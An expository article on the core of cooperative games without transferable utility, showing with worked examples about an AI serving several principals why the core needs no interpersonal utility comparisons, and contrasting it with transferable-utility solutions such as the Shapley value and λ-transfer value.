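# The core without transferable utility: avoiding comparisons of utility between people, and the indeterminacy that follows

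## Utility scales, coalitions and the core

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of people can achieve by acting together and how they might divide the result. One of its central ideas is the core, the set of outcomes that no group of participants could improve on by acting on its own. Francis Edgeworth described an early form of the core in 1881, and Donald Gillies and Lloyd Shapley later developed the modern definition.

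The core is easiest to describe when participants can transfer to one another something they all value alike, such as money. Often they cannot, and theorists then say that utility is not transferable. The core then depends only on how each person ranks the outcomes, so nobody has to judge whether one person's gain is larger than another's. Economists have long distrusted such judgements. A method of choice that avoids them is appealing for any system that serves several people at once, including an AI.

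### What a utility number records

A utility function gives each outcome a number for one person, with higher numbers for outcomes that the person prefers. Whether the numbers contain any information beyond that order depends on which relabellings are taken to preserve the information. For example, converting 10 inches to 25.4 centimetres changes the number but not the length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* applies the same idea to welfare, treating two sets of numbers as holding the same information if a permitted relabelling turns one into the other.

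Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe are the principals of one AI, meaning the people whose preferences it should serve. The AI can follow one of four plans. The three people cannot pay one another or draw lots between plans. If they reach no agreement, each works without the AI, an outcome economists call the disagreement point. The utilities below are illustrative.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
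| Plan P | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Plan Q | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Plan R | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Plan T | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| No agreement | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If these utilities are ordinal, they record only each person's ranking. We can then apply any strictly increasing function to Ana's column and a different one to Ben's. Ana's 15 for plan T could be 8 or 1,000, as long as it stays the largest number in her column.

Cardinal utilities contain more information than ordinal utilities. Only the zero and the unit of a cardinal scale can be changed, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and ratios of differences do not change when they are. Ana's utility rises by 3 from Q to P and by 8 from P to T, so if her utilities are cardinal, it is a fact about Ana that the second increase is 8/3 times as large as the first.

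The usual way to obtain such numbers is to ask about lotteries. *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, by Kaneko and Wooders, sets out the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made famous. A person whose choices between lotteries meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of a utility function, and those choices determine the function except for its zero and unit. We can place plan P on Ana's scale, without involving Ben, by offering her a choice between P for certain and a gamble between T and no agreement, then adjusting the chance of T until she is indifferent. With the numbers above, she is indifferent when the probability of T is 5/13, about 38 per cent, because P is 5 units above no agreement and T is 13 units above it.

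### Measurement and comparison are separate questions

How finely a person's utility can be measured and whether it can be compared with someone else's are separate questions, though people often merge them. Lotteries can be used to measure Ana's utility on a cardinal scale without establishing whether a unit of hers matches a unit of Ben's. Conversely, an observer might be sure that Chloe is worse off than Ana without being able to measure by how much. Mathematically, an interpersonal comparison means that people's utility scales can't be transformed independently. For example, any change of unit may have to be the same for everyone, or everyone's utility may have to be transformed by the same increasing function.

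Crossing the two questions gives four cases. A well-known rule belongs to each, and in the example the four rules pick four different plans.

| Measurement | Comparison between people | Permitted relabelling | Rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | None | Each person's own increasing function | Majority voting | P |
| Cardinal | None | Each person's own zero and own unit | Nash bargaining | Q |
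| Ordinal | Levels | One increasing function for everybody | Help the worst-off first | R |
| Cardinal | Gains and losses | Own zeros, one unit for everybody | Maximise the sum | T |

Majority voting uses only rankings. Ana and Ben prefer P to Q and to R, and Ben and Chloe prefer P to T, so P wins every pairwise vote however the three relabel their columns. With other rankings, majority preferences can fail to form a consistent order. For example, P may beat Q, and Q beat R, while R beats P. Theorists have known this since Condorcet's day, as d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) point out in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*.

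Nash bargaining selects the outcome with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point. The product is 5 × 6 × 1 = 30 for P, 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 for Q, and 27 for R. T is excluded because it leaves Chloe with less than she has without an agreement. If Ben doubles all his numbers, every product doubles and Q still has the largest, so the rule needs no common unit. It does depend on the size of the gaps within each column. If Ana's number for P rises from 7 to 14, her ranking stays the same, but the product for P rises to 72, above Q's 50.

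Maximin, the rule of helping the worst-off first, ranks plans by the lowest utility that anybody receives, so it requires comparing utility levels between people. Its best-known relative is John Rawls's difference principle. The lowest numbers are 3 for P, 4 for Q, 5 for R and 1 for T, so R wins, and it still wins if all three people's numbers are squared. But if only Chloe's numbers are multiplied by ten, the lowest numbers become 7, 4, 5 and 3, and P wins instead.

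Comparing utility levels across people adds a great deal of information to their separate rankings. d'Aspremont and Gevers count the possible patterns when nobody is indifferent between any two outcomes. If *n* people rank *s* outcomes separately, they can produce (*s*!)ⁿ patterns, against (*ns*)! when one ranking covers every pairing of a person with an outcome. For three people and four plans, the count rises from 13,824 to 479,001,600. However, *Interpersonal level comparability implies comparability of utility differences* argues that, under very general conditions, anyone who can compare levels across people can also compare gains and losses. If so, maximin needs cardinal utility after all, and the ordinal case with comparison assumes more than it appears to.

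The utilitarian rule is to maximise the sum of utilities. The totals are 18 for P, 18 for Q, 15 for R and 19 for T. Adding 100 to every number in Ben's column leaves their order unchanged, because the order depends on gains and losses, not on where anyone's zero lies. If only Ana's numbers are halved, however, the totals become 14.5, 16, 12.5 and 11.5, and Q ranks first instead of T.

Measuring each person's utility more finely is a poor substitute for comparing utilities between people. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) restates a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow for rules that rank any two alternatives using only people's utilities for those two. If such a rule must produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preference and avoid sudden jumps, then ordinal utilities without comparison permit only dictatorship, in which one fixed person's utility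 decides everything. Amartya Sen showed that the same is true of cardinal utilities without comparison. An increasing relabelling turns Ana's utilities for the two alternatives into two new numbers in the same order, and a change of zero and unit can produce the same two numbers, because a straight line passes through any two points. A rule that uses only two alternatives at a time therefore cannot use the additional precision. Nash bargaining can, because it always uses a third outcome, the disagreement point.

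### Coalitions, blocking and the core

Nash bargaining depends on what each person has without an agreement, but none of the four rules depends on what two of the three people could achieve without the third. The core depends on what every possible group could achieve. A coalition is any group of participants that could act together, from one person to everyone. For each coalition *S*, the achievable set *V*(*S*) contains every list of payoffs, one for each member, that the coalition can secure by itself.

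Suppose Ana and Ben own enough hardware to run a smaller copy of the AI, which would give each of them 6. Then *V*({Ana, Ben}) contains the list (6, 6). The other two pairs can reach only (2, 2), and each person alone can reach 2. All three together can have any of the four plans or (6, 6, 2), in which Ana and Ben run their copy and Chloe goes without. Kaneko and Wooders also include in *V*(*S*) every list that lies below an achievable one. This is mathematically convenient and gives no coalition a better option. The participants and their achievable sets together form a game with non-transferable utility, or NTU game.

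A coalition blocks an outcome if it can achieve something that all its members strictly prefer. In symbols, *S* blocks an outcome with payoffs *b* if some list *a* in *V*(*S*) has *aᵢ* > *bᵢ* for every member *i* of *S*. The core is the set of feasible outcomes that no coalition blocks. In the example:

- Chloe blocks T on her own, since she has 2 without the AI and 1 under T.
- Ana and Ben block R, because their copy gives them 6 each and R gives them 5 each.
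- All three together block the arrangement (6, 6, 2), since P gives every one of them more. They block the failure to agree for the same reason.
- Nobody blocks P. Ana and Ben would both lose by leaving it for their smaller copy, the other pairs and each person alone can reach only 2 each, and no other plan is better for all three.
- Nobody blocks Q either. The smaller copy would lift Ana from 4 to 6 but drop Ben from 7 to 6, so he refuses, and every other plan would leave Chloe worse off.

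The core is therefore P and Q. This result depends only on which outcomes each person prefers to which others, so relabelling one person's utilities cannot change it. The equal plan R and the largest total T were both ruled out by what coalitions could do alone, without weighing Ana against Chloe. Ana and Ben would outvote Chloe in a choice between P and Q, but they cannot impose P because they cannot carry it out without her. If Ana and Ben had owned no hardware, R would also have been in the core.

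In a game with transferable utility, or TU game, each coalition has one total, *v*(*S*), that its members can divide in any way. Kaneko and Wooders separate two assumptions behind that total. The rules must allow side payments, and each person's utility must rise one for one with money, so that it takes the form *u*(*x*) + *ξ*, where *u*(*x*) is the person's value for the outcome *x* and *ξ* is the money received. One assumption can hold without the other, as in a vote where everybody values money in this way but the law forbids buying votes.

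Kaneko and Wooders illustrate the difference payments make with three voters who choose between *x* and *y* by majority. Voters 1 and 2 value *x* at 10 and *y* at nothing. Voter 3 values *y* at 15 and *x* at nothing. Without payments, voters 1 and 2 choose *x*, and *x* is the whole core. With payments, voters 1 and 2 can secure a total of 20 together, while either of them can secure 15 with voter 3 by choosing *y*. An outcome in the core must give each pair at least that much. Adding the three requirements counts each voter twice and gives 50, so the three voters would need 25 between them. The largest total available is 20, so some pair can always do better and the core is empty. Kaneko and Wooders warn against reading *v*(*S*) as a comparison of people's satisfactions, since it only describes what a coalition can achieve when payments are possible.

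### Robbins's doubt

P and Q are both still open to Ana, Ben and Chloe, who cannot pay one another. On the printed scale, moving from P to Q lowers Ana's utility by 3 and Ben's by 1, and raises Chloe's by 4. Calling the move a tie, or saying that Chloe needs the gain more, requires comparing utility between people.

The classic objection to comparing utility between people comes from Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. Many English economists of his day argued that each extra pound means less to the rich than to the poor, so transfers from rich to poor raise total utility. Robbins replied that the premise holds within one person's life, but that nobody had shown it to hold between two people. Observers who disagree about whether A prefers one good to another can ask A or watch what A chooses, but no such test can show whether A gets more satisfaction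 from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction, and a blood test would not show who is right. "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people," Robbins wrote. He imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that members of his own caste enjoy a given income ten times as much as members of a lower one, a claim we could call hateful but could not refute.

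Robbins accepted that democracies treat citizens as equally capable of satisfaction, and thought the convention defensible on grounds of convenience or of ultimate values, but he objected to economists presenting it as science. Arrow brought the same doubt to the theory of collective choice in 1951, when he admitted only individual rankings as evidence. Others resisted, including John Harsanyi, who suggested that all human beings share a fundamental preference beneath their personal traits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comparisons are also harder to justify when utility measures felt pleasure, which each person knows only from the inside, than when it measures resources or what people are able to do.

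The dispute becomes a design decision when an AI has several principals. Its designers can give it a target that weighs one principal's gain against another's loss, but then someone has to supply the weights and defend them. Or they can give it a target such as the core, which needs no weights but, in this small case, doesn't settle the choice between P and Q.

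## Why relabelling utilities leaves the core unchanged

P and Q stay in the core no matter how Ana, Ben and Chloe each relabel their own utilities. The same holds in every NTU game, and the proof is short.

### The theorem and its proof

Any game with achievable sets *V*(*S*) can be relabelled by applying a strictly increasing function *fᵢ* to each person *i*'s payoffs. The functions may differ between people. If *a* is a list of payoffs, *f*(*a*) is the list in which each payoff *aᵢ* becomes *fᵢ*(*aᵢ*). In the relabelled game, a coalition *S* can achieve *f*(*a*) exactly when it could achieve *a* in the original game. We call its new achievable set *W*(*S*).

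**Theorem.** The core of the relabelled game consists of the lists *f*(*b*) for which *b* is in the core of the original game.

1. Because *fᵢ* is strictly increasing, *aᵢ* > *bᵢ* holds exactly when *fᵢ*(*aᵢ*) > *fᵢ*(*bᵢ*). Person *i* prefers the same things as before.
2. Suppose *S* blocks *b* in the original game. Then some list *a* in *V*(*S*) gives every member more than *b* does. The list *f*(*a*) is in *W*(*S*), and by step 1 it gives every member more than *f*(*b*) does. So *S* blocks *f*(*b*) in the relabelled game.
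3. Suppose instead that *S* blocks *f*(*b*) in the relabelled game. Every list in *W*(*S*) is the relabelling of exactly one list in *V*(*S*), so we can undo the relabelling and apply step 1 in reverse. *S* therefore blocks *b* in the original game.
4. Everyone together can achieve *b* exactly when they can achieve *f*(*b*). The feasible, unblocked lists therefore match one for one, which proves the theorem.

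We have to relabel what coalitions can achieve as well as the plans. If we square Ana's numbers and multiply Ben's by ten, their smaller copy of the AI gives them (36, 60) instead of (6, 6). Plan R gives them (25, 50), so they still block it. Plan Q gives them (16, 70), so Ben still refuses to leave Q for the copy.

The functions must be strictly increasing. If Ana's function sent both 5 and 6 to the same number, it would lose her preference for the copy over R. She would no longer count as gaining, and R would enter the core. For *W*(*S*) to contain every list below an achievable one, as *V*(*S*) does, it is also enough that each *fᵢ* is continuous and takes every real value. A jump in *fᵢ* could leave a gap in the payoffs, and filling the gap would add lists that correspond to no outcome.

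The theorem rules out comparisons between people because each person's utilities can be relabelled by a separate function. Suppose an observer says that Ben, with 7 under plan Q, is better off than Ana, with 4. Multiplying Ana's column by ten reverses that statement but leaves the core unchanged, so the core cannot depend on whether the statement is true. The same argument applies to any claim that one person's gain is larger than another's loss.

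### The core without numbers

We can also define the core without utilities. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, began from a set of outcomes and a dominance relation between them, and described the core as the outcomes from which there is no tendency to move away. Shapley and Martin Shubik had already written about games with ordinal utilities in a 1953 abstract, which Aumann and Peleg (1960) cite in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments*.

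*On the Existence of the Core of a Characteristic Function Game* (Ishikawa and Nakamura, 1979) defines the core without using any numbers. Its game consists of the people, the outcomes, and a list of the outcomes that each coalition can bring about. An outcome *x* dominates *y* if some coalition can bring about *x* and all its members prefer *x* to *y*. The core is the set of outcomes that no outcome dominates.

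In the example, each person alone can bring about "no agreement", Ana and Ben together can also bring about "copy", and all three together can bring about any outcome. They rank the outcomes as follows.

| Person | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Ana | T, P, copy, R, Q, no agreement |
| Ben | P, Q, copy, R, T, no agreement |
| Chloe | Q, R, P, then copy and no agreement equally, then T |

Each earlier blocking move is now a case of dominance, and P and Q are again the only undominated outcomes. This formulation has no utilities to relabel, so the theorem follows immediately.

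Ishikawa and Nakamura don't require complete rankings, only that nobody's strict preferences form a cycle. If Ben could not decide between P and Q, the core would still be P and Q, because Ana and Chloe disagree about those two plans.

### Adding lotteries

So far the AI has had to pick a plan with certainty. If it may also draw lots between plans, lotteries become outcomes too, and the core depends on how people rank them, which their rankings of the plans alone don't determine.

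Suppose Ana and Ben share a different AI, which can follow plan X, Y or Z. Ana likes X best and Z least, and Ben has the opposite ranking. Without the AI, each gets an outcome exactly as bad for them as their own worst plan. If the AI cannot draw lots, all three plans are in the core, because switching from one to another always makes one person worse off.

If each person now has utility 1 for their best plan, 0.5 for Y and 0 for their worst, a fair coin toss between X and Z gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, the same as Y. Neither would gain from replacing the toss with Y, so the toss is in the core. Every other lottery over the three plans is also in the core, because any change that helps Ana hurts Ben.

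Raising both people's utility for Y from 0.5 to 0.9 doesn't change how they rank the three plans. But both now prefer Y to the coin toss, so together they block the toss. They also block every other lottery that gives some chance to both X and Z, because moving equal amounts of probability from those two plans to Y helps both people. The core shrinks to lotteries between X and Y and lotteries between Y and Z, including each of the three plans for certain. If both people's utility for Y were 0.4, they would block Y in favour of the coin toss.

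This does not contradict the theorem. Ana's ranking of lotteries stays the same if we square her *expected* utilities after working them out, but it can change if we square her utilities for the plans *before* averaging, because the average of the squares generally differs from the square of the average.

Kaneko and Wooders separate a person's attitude to risk from their preferences over outcomes that are certain. When those preferences fit the money-based form *u*(*x*) + *ξ*, the person's utility for lotteries takes the form *φ*(*u*(*x*) + *ξ*), where *φ* is an increasing function that represents their attitude to risk. Learning *φ* requires asking about lotteries, so an AI that may randomise needs to know more about each person than one that may not. It still does not need to compare utilities between people, because multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten changes neither his choices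 between lotteries nor the core.

### Approximate cores

Breaking away from an agreement usually takes effort, so people may not do it for a small gain. Theorists allow for this with the ε-core, which keeps an outcome unless some coalition can raise every member's payoff by more than a small number ε. But ε is an amount of utility, so relabelling utilities can change the ε-core. Ana and Ben would each gain 1 by leaving plan R for their copy, so R belongs to the ε-core when ε is 1. If both of them double their utility numbers, each gains 2 from the same move, and R is no longer in the ε-core for that ε.

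In *Meaningful and Meaningless Solutions for Cooperative N-person Games*, Pekeč calls a statement about a game meaningless if its truth depends on which acceptable scale we choose. By this definition, "R is in the ε-core" is meaningless when utilities are ordinal.

An ε measured in money is easier to interpret. In the three-voter game from Kaneko and Wooders, where payments are possible and the core is empty, the pairs can secure 20, 15 and 15. The split (25/3, 25/3, 10/3) leaves every pair 10/3 short of what it could secure. No split can make the largest shortfall smaller, because the amounts the pairs can secure add up to 50 and any split of 20 gives the pairs a total of 40, so the three shortfalls always add up to 10. A charge of 10/3 on any coalition that breaks away would therefore be just enough to make this split stable.

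Without payments, we can still describe the burden of breaking away concretely. Suppose setting up the copy would take Ana and Ben a day's work each. We ask each of them whether they prefer "copy and a day's work" to R. The work becomes part of the outcome the coalition can achieve, so the theorem applies again.

Restricting the size of coalitions also relaxes the core, and it needs no utility scale. If only coalitions of two or more people can block, Chloe cannot block T by herself, and the core becomes P, Q and T. If only the coalition of all three people can block, the core also includes R. Relabelling utilities cannot change either result, because each remaining coalition blocks exactly what it blocked before the relabelling.

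### Emptiness and convexity

Whether a game has an empty core also depends only on how each player ranks the outcomes. The theorem matches, outcome for outcome, the cores before and after relabelling, so if one is empty, the other is too.

Ishikawa and Nakamura give a test for whether the core is empty that depends only on which coalitions can bring about which outcomes. For each outcome, we pick one coalition that can bring it about. The game passes if, however we pick them, some person belongs to all the chosen coalitions. A game that fails has an empty core for at least one set of rankings. When the number of outcomes is finite, a game that passes has a non-empty core for every set of rankings.

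When any two of three voters can impose any alternative, the core is never empty with two alternatives, because any two majorities share a voter. With three alternatives it can be empty, because voters 1 and 2 can impose the first, 2 and 3 the second, and 1 and 3 the third, and no voter belongs to all three pairs. The rankings that empty it are the ones that produce Condorcet's voting cycle. When only a coalition's size matters, there is an arithmetic test, which Ishikawa and Nakamura credit to Polishchuk. The test counts, for each alternative, how many people could drop out and still leave a coalition large enough to impose it. The core is non-empty for all rankings exactly when these counts add up to less than the number of people. With 100 people and four plans that all need the same level of support, guaranteeing a non-empty core means requiring at least 76 people to impose a plan.

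Convexity, by contrast, depends on the scale. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Suppose Ana and Ben can divide ten hours of computing time, get nothing without an agreement, and have utilities equal to their hours. The set of achievable utilities is convex, with a straight edge from (10, 0) to (0, 10). If we square both people's utilities, the endpoints become (100, 0) and (0, 100). Their midpoint, (50, 50), would require about 7.1 hours each, but Ana and Ben have only ten hours in total, so the set is no longer convex. The core still consists of every division that uses all ten hours.

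This matters for methods that search for outcomes by maximising a weighted sum of utilities. On the original scale, equal weights make the five-hour split one of the best options. On the squared scale, the split gives a total of 50, while giving all the time to one person gives 100, and the split does not maximise the weighted sum for any positive weights.

Theorists also call whole games convex, roughly when larger coalitions have more to gain from cooperation. *Convex and Exact Games with Non-transferable Utility* (Csóka, Herings and colleagues, 2010) compares several versions of this idea. One of them, ordinal convexity, uses only overlaps and unions of achievable sets. If coalitions *S* and *T* can each achieve a payoff list, then either the people they share or the two coalitions combined must also be able to achieve it. A strictly increasing relabelling preserves this condition. Cardinal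 convexity instead depends on sums of payoff lists, which squaring doesn't preserve.

Csóka and colleagues illustrate the difference between ordinal and cardinal convexity with a three-person game in which everyone together can share a total of 2. Persons 1 and 2 can achieve (0, 2), and persons 1 and 3 can achieve (0, 1). Adding these gives (0, 2, 1), whose total of 3 exceeds 2, so the game is not cardinally convex, although it is ordinally convex. They prove that every ordinally convex game has a non-empty core and that, for each coalition, some core outcome gives its members no more than they could achieve by themselves. They also found a cardinally convex game that lacks the second property.

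### Other rules that use only rankings

The core shares ordinal invariance with many other concepts. The set of Pareto optimal outcomes has it, as Kaneko and Wooders note, because "better for someone and worse for nobody" refers only to each person's own preferences. Stability in matching has it too. A match between doctors and hospitals is stable if no doctor or hospital prefers to be unmatched and no doctor and hospital both prefer each other to their current partners.

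Voting rules that use only rankings are invariant too, including some that add numbers across people. The Borda count gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking. With 3 points for a first place and 0 for a last, plans P, Q, R and T score 6, 5, 4 and 3. Relabelling utilities cannot change these scores, but the rule counts a step up Ana's ranking as equal to a step up Chloe's. The rule "Always do what Ana wants" is also invariant and picks T under any relabelling. Ordinal invariance shows that a rule does not use comparisons of utility, but it does not guarantee that the rule treats people fairly.

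### Invariance and the axioms for the core

Many rules are invariant to relabelling, so something else must set the core apart. Theorists look for it by proving that the core is the only solution that satisfies a certain list of axioms. Peleg (1985), in *An axiomatization of the core of cooperative games without side payments*, did this for games with a non-empty core. The axioms, none of which concerns relabelling, are that the solution always selects something, gives nobody less than they could get alone, and is consistent between a game and its reduced games, in both directions.

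A reduced game describes the position of those who remain when some people leave with their agreed payoffs. In the version Peleg used, the remaining people can still cooperate with those who left, as long as those who left receive their agreed payoffs. Consistency requires the original agreement to remain a solution for the people who stay.

Bhattacharya (2025), in *A look back at the core of games in characteristic function form*, shows that the core can fail this requirement. Two people who cooperate can each get up to 2, and either one alone gets nothing. The outcome (1, 2) is in the core because person 2 cannot do better and so will not help to block it. But if person 2 leaves with 2, person 1 faces a one-person game in which 2 is available, so a payoff of 1 is not in the core of that game.

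Most earlier results avoid such cases by assuming that a cut in one member's payoff always lets the others gain. Bhattacharya objects that this implicitly assumes some transfer of utility. A couple who pool their income can share out one partner's loss so that both are better off than before they shared it, but a couple on a date usually can't turn one person's lost enjoyment into enjoyment for the other.

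Bhattacharya's alternative assumes that people who leave never return. Those who remain may renegotiate if they could secure their agreed payoffs by themselves. Otherwise they keep what was agreed, and smaller groups can do whatever they could do before. The core is the only solution that satisfies four axioms: consistency in this sense, its converse, the existence of a solution for one-person games, and the absence of any feasible alternative that is better for everyone.

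The first half of the proof shows that any solution satisfying the axioms lies inside the core. Suppose a solution included an outcome that coalition *S* could block. When everyone else leaves, *S* may renegotiate, and consistency requires the old agreement to remain a solution for *S*. But *S* can achieve something better for all its members, which contradicts the last axiom. The second half builds up from one-person games and uses the converse of consistency to show that the solution includes every core outcome.

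The proof does not use invariance, which follows from the result because the axioms lead to the core and the core is invariant. Invariance could not replace any of the four axioms either. Bhattacharya shows that each axiom is needed by giving a solution that violates only that axiom. One of these solutions keeps every outcome that no single person would block, another keeps every outcome that the whole group would not block, and the other two select nothing in any game with more than one person. All four solutions are ordinally invariant, so assuming invariance would not have excluded them.

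Some characterisations of the core use axioms that refer to utility scales. *An Axiomatization of the Core of Market Games*, which deals with transferable utility, includes an axiom about adding games together. One of Bhattacharya's further results uses distances between sets of payoffs, and another uses an axiom that compares payoffs between people. This last axiom applies to coalitions that leave out just one person. It forbids an outcome if a solution for such a coalition on its own would give its worst-off member more than the outcome gives any member of the coalition. The core satisfies this axiom on every scale, because each member would then get more than the outcome gives them, so the coalition would block it.

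## Solutions that put people on a common scale: transferable utility and λ-transfers

The core never adds one person's utility to another's. Many other solutions do, which requires a justification for counting a unit of one person's utility as equal to a unit of someone else's. The usual justification is money. Lloyd Shapley proposed another, which is to derive the rate of exchange between people's utilities from the game itself.

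Suppose Dana and Eli share an AI that can follow policy P or policy Q. P gives them utilities of (6, 2), Q gives them (4, 5), and failing to agree gives them (0, 0). The total is 8 for P and 9 for Q, so maximising the sum selects Q. If we triple Dana's utilities, P gives (18, 2) and Q gives (12, 5). The totals are now 20 and 17, so maximising the sum selects P, although neither person's ranking of the policies has changed.

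The NTU core is {P, Q} in both cases. Dana and Eli each prefer either policy to no agreement, and switching from either policy to the other makes one of them worse off.

### Money as the common unit

If Dana and Eli can pay each other, we can read the numbers as thousands of pounds. Eli would then pay up to £3,000 to move from P to Q, and Dana would accept the move for anything over £2,000. If they choose Q and Eli pays her £2,500, they end up with (6.5, 2.5), which both prefer to P, so together they block P. The core now consists of every division of Q's total of 9 that leaves neither below 0.

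Money fixes the unit of each person's scale, so tripling Dana's numbers is no longer a harmless relabelling. It would mean that she is willing to pay three times as much.

Adding up amounts of money does not require comparing people's satisfactions. Kaneko and Wooders prove that, when payments are possible, an arrangement is Pareto optimal for a coalition exactly when the members' valuations add up to the coalition's total, *v*(*S*). The sum therefore identifies the arrangements that no payment could improve for everyone. This argument no longer applies if Dana and Eli can't pay each other. Dana then loses 2 in a move from P to Q and gets no compensation, so choosing Q because its total is 9 rather than 8 means weighing Eli's gain against her loss.

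The money-based form of utility also requires strong assumptions about preferences. Kaneko and Wooders set out four conditions that are together equivalent to it. The first three are that people can rank all combinations of outcome and money, that they prefer more money to less, and that some amount of money can make up for any change in outcome. The fourth and most demanding is that if Dana is indifferent between two combinations, she remains indifferent when the same sum of money is added to both. What she would pay for Q therefore cannot depend on how rich she is. Economists call this the absence of income effects.

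Kaneko and Wooders defend the fourth condition as an approximation for people whose incomes are large compared with the payments. The theory also leaves out limits on what people can afford. If Eli had only £1,000, he could not compensate Dana for leaving P, and P would be in the core again. Kaneko and Wooders recommend an NTU game instead when income effects matter.

When outcomes involve lotteries, the sum works with expected utilities only if each person is also neutral towards risk in money, valuing a coin toss between two amounts as much as their average. Kaneko and Wooders argue that this is reasonable for people who face similar situations repeatedly and can borrow or save to even out their gains and losses.

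The TU core is ordinally invariant if we relabel the payoffs correctly. With payments, Dana and Eli can achieve any payoffs *a* and *b* with *a* + *b* ≤ 9. After we triple Dana's scale, the same arrangements satisfy *a*/3 + *b* ≤ 9, and the two cores contain the same outcomes. But the relabelled game is no longer a TU game, because its payoffs do not trade one for one. The core changes only if we add the tripled numbers as if they were still pounds.

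### Dividing the total

The core of a TU game is often large and sometimes empty, so theorists have proposed solutions that pick a single division. The best known, the Shapley value (1953), gives each person the average amount that their arrival adds to the total when people join one at a time in a random order.

In the three-voter game with an empty core, voter 3 adds 15 when arriving second and nothing when arriving first or last. Two of the six possible orders put voter 3 second, so voter 3's average contribution is 5. Voters 1 and 2 get 7.5 each. They reach this division by choosing *x*, which is worth 10 to each of them, and each transferring 2.5 to voter 3.

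The nucleolus makes the largest shortfall of any coalition as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. In the three-voter game, it is the split given earlier, (25/3, 25/3, 10/3).

Dana and Eli each get 4.5 under both the Shapley value and the nucleolus. To reach this split, they follow Q and Eli pays Dana £500. If we tripled Dana's numbers and still treated them as money, the total would be 20 and each would get 10, which is only 3.33 on Dana's original scale. These solutions use the size of each number as well as the coalitions' options, so they depend on a unit that means the same for everyone.

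### Pekeč's tests of scale

Pekeč examined which statements about solutions to TU games remain true when coalitions' totals are measured on another scale. He first multiplied every total by the same positive number, as when converting dollars into marks. The core, the nucleolus and the Shapley value all change in proportion, so the conversion doesn't affect whether a statement such as "this person gets 40 per cent of the total" is true.

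He then added the same constant to every coalition's total, and most statements failed. He illustrated this with two companies, X and Y, considering a merger. X is worth $1 million, Y is worth $2 million and the merged company would be worth $5 million. The government then abolishes a licence fee of $1 million, which raises the worth of any company doing business by that amount. In the last row of the table, we instead add 1 to each owner's payoff scale.

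| Situation | X alone | Y alone | Merged | What X's owners get in the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 to 3 |
| Licence fee abolished | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 to 3 |
| Each owner's zero shifted by 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 2 to 4 |

Suppose the merger agreement gives X's owners 30 per cent. That was acceptable when the merged company was worth 5, because 1.5 is more than they could get alone. Without the fee, the company is worth 6 and their share is 1.8, but they would do better by staying separate. Their share under the Shapley value also changes, from 40 per cent to about 41.7 per cent. Pekeč proved that in every game, for any division that gives everybody a positive share, one choice of constant puts the division in the core and another takes it out.

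This result comes from adding the same constant to every coalition's total, which changes the game itself. It does not show that TU solutions depend on where each person sets the zero of their utility scale. Two separate companies pay the fee twice and a merged company pays it once, so abolishing the fee cuts the gain from merging from 2 to 1. Shifting each owner's zero by 1 instead adds 2 to the merged total, because two owners share it, so the gain from merging stays at 2 and every core payoff rises by exactly 1. Only the owners' percentage shares of the total change, because they depend on where zero is.

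Pekeč also points out that the Shapley value would pass his second test if we added the constant to the worth of the empty coalition too, because the value uses only differences between totals. The core and the nucleolus would still fail.

In a third test, Pekeč allowed the coalitions' totals to be transformed by any increasing function, which preserves only their order. There are 13 possible orders for a two-person game and 47,293 for a three-person game. A solution that used only this order could give at most that many answers, while the usual solutions have infinitely many. He concludes that for any solution with infinitely many possible answers, a true statement about what it gives can become false under such a transformation in at least one game.

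The third test does not conflict with the ordinal invariance of the NTU core, because Pekeč relabels the totals of coalitions, whereas the earlier theorem is about relabeling each person's payoffs while keeping track of what every coalition can achieve. The choice between P and Q was reversed by changing one person's unit and leaving the others' alone, and none of Pekeč's tests does this.

### The λ-transfer value

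In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Shapley (1967) suggested a way to use TU solutions when players cannot pay each other. Negotiators may compare utilities to find the most efficient outcome, which has the largest total, or an equitable one, which shares the gains fairly. Shapley accepts an outcome as a value of the game only if some set of scaling factors for the players' utilities makes it both efficient and equitable. He published the method in 1969, and theorists now call such an outcome a λ-transfer value.

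Aumann (1983), in *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, gives a precise definition, which we can follow in four steps.

1. Choose a positive comparison weight *λᵢ* for each person *i*.
2. For each coalition *S*, find the largest weighted sum of utilities that its members can reach with a payoff list in *V*(*S*). Treat this sum as the coalition's total in a TU game.
3. Work out the Shapley value of that TU game.
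4. Divide each person's share by that person's weight. If everyone together can achieve the resulting payoffs without transfers, they are a λ-transfer value. If not, try other weights.

The transfers in the TU game are imaginary, and the final outcome doesn't use any.

Suppose Dana and Eli have 100 hours of computing time to divide. Dana's utility for *x* hours is *x*, and Eli's utility for *y* hours is √*y*. Without an agreement, neither gets any time, so each has utility 0 alone and the Shapley value gives each half of the weighted total.

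If both weights are 1, the total *x* + √*y* is largest when Eli gets a quarter of an hour and Dana gets the rest. The total is then 100.25, half of which is about 50.1. Eli would need more than 2,500 hours to reach a utility of 50.1, so these weights fail at step 4.

To find weights that work, we keep Dana's weight at 1 and call Eli's *λ*. Moving a small amount of time from Dana to Eli lowers her utility by 1 unit per hour and raises his weighted utility by *λ*/(2√*y*) per hour. The weighted total is greatest when these rates are equal, so *λ* = 2√*y*. Equal shares of that total also require *x* = *λ*√*y*. Together these conditions give *x* = 2*y*, so Dana gets 66.7 hours, Eli gets 33.3, and Eli's weight is about 11.5. Each person's weighted utility is then 66.7, and no transfer is needed.

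If Eli's utility were *y* instead of √*y*, both weights would be 1 and each person would get 50 hours.

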